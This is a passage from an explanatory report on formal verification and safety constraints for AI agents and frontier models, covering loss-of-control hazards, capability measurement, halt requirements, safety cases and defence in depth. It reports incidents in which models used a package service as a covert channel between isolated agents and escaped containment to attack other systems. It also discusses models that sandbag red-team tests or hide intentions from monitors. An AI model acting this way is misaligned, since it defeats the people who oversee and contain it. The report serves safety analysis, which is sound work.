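Sterling's theorem is about a design in the typed lambda calculus, a small formal language for describing programs, but the agents run on ordinary software. Sterling acknowledges that such software has bugs and recommends a separate layer to monitor for the behaviour that the design rules out. The proof is also on paper, and a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains it, though the induction is short enough for a reader to check.

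Looking for bugs in the real code now takes little effort. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a toolkit for building agents into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on timing, like the overspending in the budget example. Tolmach and Klaus note that such an exercise can find many bugs without establishing that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

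One way to narrow the gap is to prove properties of the compiled program, the version that a processor runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the method automatically converts each test into a formal specification, and Claude then proves that no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test. The proofs total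 about 180 million lines in the language used by Rocq, a program that checks proofs. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs do not cover other ways of using the libraries or larger inputs. They also rely on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, so an error in that model could invalidate the guarantee on a real machine. Because the test programs do only one thing at a time, the proofs do not rule out race conditions.

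Proofs about compiled code don't depend on the compiler, which may have bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this advantage as one reason for a similar project on x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V. The project's first result is a machine-checked proof that covers a whole Linux program.

A program can run without crashing and still break rules that matter to its users, for example by letting two agents spend $105,000 out of a shared $100,000. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, or invariants, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that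 people mean many different things by "formally verified".

"No crashes" is a convenient condition because it applies to every library, so nobody has to work out what each one is for. Proving more requires a specification, which a published standard sometimes provides. OpenNET reports that, in the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format.

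The meta-agent in Agentic Redux would be a good candidate for this kind of proof, because its task is simple and Sterling has already specified it formally. A proof about its code would remove the need to assume that the code matches the design. The company would still have to make sure that no agent can spend money by another route, and that $100,000 is the right limit.

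## Loss of control of a frontier model: constraints that are hard to observe

Many of the conditions people would like to impose on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) depend on what a model is able to do, because they are meant to prevent loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company cannot look up what a model is able to do the way it can look up how much of its budget its agents have spent.

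Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, report that some researchers consider loss of control a harm in itself, but the more common view is that it is a hazard, a state that can lead to harm. The corresponding constraint, that the system must stay under control, would only repeat that the other constraints must hold, because in the theory behind STPA a system has escaped control whenever it violates its safety constraints. Analysts therefore have to name more specific states.

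### From losses to constraints

In the 2025 study, losses are outcomes in the world, such as human extinction, economic collapse or authoritarian control, and hazards are states of the system that can lead to them. Barrett and colleagues go through a control loop part by part and list ways AI could make each part fail. They try the method on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The study covers only a simple kind of control loop that is already in operation. It leaves out groups of agents and systems that modify their own training, and the researchers consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI more capable than people.

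*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a more specific case, an AI coding agent used inside the company that developed it. Such an agent can change the company's code, and perhaps the software that trains and tests its successors. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

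They list six losses, including the theft of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. Eight hazards can lead to these losses. In shortened form, four of them are:

- **H-1:** The AI system has more permissions than its task requires.
- **H-4:** Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model.
- **H-6:** The system acts faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene.
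- **H-7:** The system influences the criteria, tools or data that people use to evaluate it.

Each hazard has one constraint that forbids it, a second that applies if it arises anyway, and a third for recovery after a loss. For H-1, the first constraint is least privilege, which a program can check once somebody lists the permissions for each task.

The researchers worked from public documents about several developers, so the company is a composite. They haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they note that other analysts could have produced a different list.

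### Can anyone measure H-4?

The first constraint for H-4, called SC-4a, is that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level of the deployed model at all times. If *s* is the level of capability that the safeguards can handle and *c* is the model's actual capability, this is the invariant

□(s ≥ c).

SC-4a resembles the budget condition, but nobody can observe either of its numbers. The table lists its terms, with a possible substitute for each.

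| Term | Measurable substitute | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual capabilities | Scores on tests of dangerous tasks | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out, or that the model hid |
| Autonomy level | Permissions, and the longest run without a human check | Access that nobody meant to give |
| Safeguards | A list of controls, and the results of attacks on them | Attacks that nobody tried |
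| Match or exceed | A table of the safeguards required at each capability level | Whether those safeguards are enough |
| At all times | A new test after every change of model | New tools, or better ways of using the same model |

The first row is the most serious problem because testing can underestimate *c*. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may still succeed with better instructions, more time or the help of other agents. A test score is therefore a lower bound on *c*. SC-4a requires an upper bound, so checking that s ≥ c_test does not show that s ≥ c.

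The usual remedy is to add a margin *m* and require s ≥ c_test + m. Engineers could calculate the margins for the train and the airfield robot from the longest possible delay and the greatest possible acceleration, but there is no equation for how much a model's abilities might exceed its test scores. Testers can narrow the gap by training the model on the dangerous task and seeing whether it still fails, but only for tasks they have thought of.

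People also disagree about how to interpret results they already have. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, at which the company has promised to stop further development until it specifies adequate safeguards. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. The policy describes the level in words, for example as the ability to carry out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target with no human guidance. Two people can read the same log and disagree about whether the strategy was new or the target well defended.

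The fallback, SC-4b, requires the system to detect when the model's capabilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. This detection depends on the same measurement as SC-4a, so if a test underestimates the model's capabilities, the developer violates SC-4a without knowing it and nothing triggers SC-4b. The file agent's fallback did not have this weakness, because a program can detect that a backup copy is missing.

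The third constraint, SC-4c, applies after a loss. It prohibits the model from resuming work until the developer has validated the safeguards against the model's *demonstrated* capability level. People can observe this level, unlike the *actual* capabilities in SC-4a, because by then the model has shown what it can do.

The July break-in was one such demonstration. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used them as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated, which a list of the models' permissions would not have included. They reached the internet through the same service, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

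OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually attack the containment. This is a better substitute than a test score because it tests the safeguards directly against the abilities they must contain. But a model could deliberately underperform in these attacks so that it can escape later. If the attackers are the models to be contained, the results also depend on the system under evaluation, which is hazard H-7. A developer who uses this method to check SC-4a therefore needs other evidence that the attacking models are using their full abilities.

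### Conditions on what changes around the model

Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM, a method for finding how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. Two of the patterns they found lead to H-4 and are easier to monitor than the hazard itself.

In one, the company replaces the model overnight, but its monitoring still uses settings chosen for the old model. A program can check the condition

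□(model in use ∈ models the monitors were calibrated for).

This prevents a company from giving staff a new model before anyone has calibrated the monitors, though it does not establish that the calibration was good.

In the other, controls weaken gradually. Exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable on its own. The researchers recommend tracking figures such as the number and age of exceptions, and the volume of AI-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity. A developer could turn these into limits, such as "no exception lasts more than 30 days without a new approval." Nobody knows which limits keep safeguards adequate, so a breach is a reason to investigate but is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

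Restricting a model also requires somebody with the authority to do it. In the published frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand a model's deployment, but none that could reduce it. Companies may have assigned the authority to reduce deployment internally. If they haven't, a monitor could detect the mismatch in SC-4b and have nobody to report it to.

### A requirement with a clock in it

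Stopping a model is easier to specify than knowing its abilities. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company states that a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If *t* is the number of seconds since the order, the requirement is

□(halt ordered ∧ t > 35 → no model output).

A tester can give the order, start a clock and watch the output. One late token is enough to show a violation.

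The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The 35-second delay occurs because the servers cache the permission to run a model for a short time instead of checking it before every output. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system, adds that model output also stops if the central system goes down, so an outage interrupts research instead of leaving the models unsupervised.

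A halt that takes 35 seconds can still leave time for many actions. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each agent in a group that size called a tool every five seconds, the group could make 70,000 calls in that time. The requirement also covers only the model's output, so a script that an agent has already started could keep running, and the halt would not retrieve data that has already been sent outside.

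The larger gap comes before anyone gives the order to stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how a research model got onto the internet on 20 September 2026. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand for another two and a half hours. Carlucci and colleagues had identified this type of problem in June, in which the command to kill the agent comes too late. They highlight slow decision procedures and delayed feedback as causes.

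Their constraint on speed, SC-6a, is meant to rule this out. It requires the delay in detection and intervention to be "shorter than" the system's "operational velocity". As written, nobody can check this, because a delay is a time and a velocity is a rate. A version with matching units would be

T_detect + T_decide + T_stop < T_harm,

where T_harm is the time the system needs to do serious damage. OpenAI's figure is a bound on T_stop. A company can measure T_detect and T_decide in drills, although a drill tells it only about misbehaviour that the monitors recognise. T_harm depends on what the model can do, which is the unknown quantity in SC-4a. A shorter halt is useful whatever T_harm is, but nobody can establish that 35 seconds is short enough without an estimate of it.

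### Breaking up "will not cause a catastrophe"

Safety cases start from an even vaguer requirement, that an advanced AI system be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) proposed an early framework for arguing this, adapted from methods such as FMEA. The developer first describes the whole system, including its monitors and human staff, and then replaces "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes that must not occur, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the server or AI systems developing weapons of mass destruction. The developer then argues that none of these outcomes will occur, first for each part of the system and then for parts acting together.

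In the first example, a program can measure how much data leaves the network. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 GB and the network lets out at most 1 GB an hour. Sending out a complete copy would then take about 42 days, which gives the company time to notice. The calculation must allow for compression, and somebody could still carry a disk out of the building. The second example has no such measurement, because the knowledge needed for a weapon may fit on a few pages and look like ordinary science.

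Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that an outcome will not occur:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause it even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system could not cause it given the restrictions in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause it but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

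The researchers expect developers to rely on the later kinds of argument as models improve, and these depend less on what people can observe. Developers can support a control argument with network limits and halt times. To support a trustworthiness argument, they have to rule out that a model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, and the researchers think this probably requires fundamental advances in research.

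Splitting the claim also divides the permitted risk. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the probability of a catastrophe. If the developer lists five outcomes and accepts a 0.1% chance of each, the total risk could reach 0.5%. To stay within the limit without further assumptions, the developer would need to bound each outcome's probability at about 0.02%. The total would still cover only the listed outcomes.

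Developers have since adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power is a challenge.

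The guidelines are more specific about procedure than about outcomes. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article from the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn, each safety case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team writes a dissenting report, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These rules assign the power to restrict a model, and Carlucci and colleagues could not find such an assignment in the published frameworks. The alert rule is also an ordinary invariant with a deadline. A company can follow all these rules and still accept a bad argument, so the rules support the claim about catastrophe only to the extent that the reviewers judge well.

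### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI's plan relies on four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, containment, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. In this approach, called defence in depth, the hope is that if one layer fails, another will prevent or at least limit the harm.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether the approach works for alignment techniques. They compare seven techniques with seven failure modes, defined as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape the model's behaviour, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. One of the failure modes is a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Combining techniques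 adds less protection when several fail under the same condition, and would add none if all had identical failure modes.

Suppose each of four safeguards misses a dangerous action 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four miss the same action once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that in 2% of cases the model deliberately hides what it does and all four safeguards miss the action. In the remaining cases they miss independently, at a rate of about 8%, so each still misses 10% overall. All four now fail together in about 2% of cases, 200 times as often. Tests of each safeguard alone would show the same 10% miss rate in both situations.

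The comparison of techniques is a conceptual analysis that identifies conditions several techniques share, but it can't provide the 2% figure. Estimating that figure would require testing all the safeguards against the same deceptive model, which may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Safeguards that share no technology can also fail together if the same people maintain them. In Carlucci and colleagues' model of the company, one set of policies determines the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds. Staff under pressure to work faster may loosen all three. An invariant for defence in depth should therefore specify more than the number of layers. For example, it could require that no single person or setting can disable both containment and monitoring. An auditor can check this from the access rules.

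### The case for a formal guarantee

Some researchers want to replace arguments of this kind with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme with three components:

- A **world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

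The learned train controller from earlier in this report is a small example. Its specification is that the train stops in time, its world model is the equations of motion, and its verifier is a theorem prover.

The programme grades each component by level. The lowest level for specifications is having none. Judgments learned from human feedback rank higher, though people can only test them, not read them. Conditions that people can inspect and audit rank above those, and a specification that covers everything people might want in every context ranks highest. A narrow task such as controlling a train doesn't need the highest level, because it requires no theory of human values. It is harder to decide which level a general-purpose agent needs, because its developer doesn't know which effects it could have.

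The verifier has advanced most since 2024. Claude's machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries show that writing proofs is no longer the main obstacle for many programs, and solvers can now verify small neural controllers together with their equations of motion. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has also funded similar work through its Safeguarded AI programme. The other two components have advanced more slowly for general-purpose agents. Nobody has a world model that predicts how people will respond to an agent's emails, and the learned safe sets for such agents are supported by test results rather than proofs.

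### Three objections

One objection is that the most important terms are hard to formalise. Deceiving somebody roughly means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so a formal condition would need variables for the model's beliefs and intentions as well as its words. OpenAI uses a monitor to check models' written reasoning for plans to cheat. This is only a partial substitute for such a condition, because it misses any intention the model doesn't write down. "Harm" is hard to formalise because, although people can observe many harms, they disagree about which ones count and how to weigh them against benefits.

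Supporters of formal methods can avoid some of these terms. For example, the invariant "The agent sends no payment without a signed approval" prevents many frauds without defining deception. This works when the deception depends on an action that a program can recognise, but it does not help if a model persuades a manager to sign.

Another objection, from Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that a proof is about symbols and gives a strong guarantee about the physical world only if the model of that world is complete and accurate enough. Dickson sees no near-term prospect of such a model for a human body or a society. The faulty cruise-control model shows that an error in even a simple world model can make a proof worthless. A probabilistic model can represent some of its own uncertainty, but it can't assign the right probability to an event it leaves out.

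In the July break-in, for example, a proof that the agents had no internet access would probably have assumed that the package service only stored packages. The proof could have been valid, and the agents could still have used the service to reach the internet.

The last objection comes from computability theory. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will harm people. The argument works for any specific harm, such as deleting a database:

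1. Assume that a checker always gives the right answer to "Will this program ever delete the database?"
2. Take any program P. Write a new program Q that runs P in isolation, so that P can't affect the database, and deletes the database when P finishes.
3. Q deletes the database exactly when P finishes. The checker's answer about Q therefore tells us whether P ever finishes.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. So the checker cannot exist.

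Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Neither better computers nor more intelligent AI can remove this limit.

### Systems designed to be checked

The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A developer only needs to build one useful system and prove that it meets a condition. A checker can return "not proved" whenever it can't find a proof, and the developer can then refuse to run the program. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, but it will accept no harmful ones, provided the specification and the world model are right.

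De Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make this argument for AI. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but propose building models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned and requiring every model to stop after finitely many steps. The limit on steps removes the obstacle in the proof above, because a program with such a limit always finishes.

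Other systems in this report use the same principle without proving anything about the AI. The checker in the shared-budget example doesn't need to predict what its agents will propose, and OpenAI's halt system stops a research job whichever model the job runs.

So undecidability is the weakest of the three objections in practice. It also overstates the difficulty for a single answer from a language model, because producing one takes a limited amount of arithmetic and always finishes. The difficulty there comes from the number of possible inputs. The other two objections still apply to a design that can be checked. Under De Melo and colleagues' proposal, for instance, somebody still has to define "aligned" precisely enough to prove that the first operation is aligned.

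In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, considers how far established engineering practice could help. High-reliability engineers know in detail what a product must do and under what conditions, and they understand the product well enough to show that it will do it. Byrnes argues that their methods are valuable where such a specification exists, but that we don't have one for an AI meant to invent things and act in situations its designers never considered.

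Engineers can specify the halt system, test it and prove properties of its code, much as they would for a train's brakes. But they have no comparable specification for recognising when somebody should order a halt.
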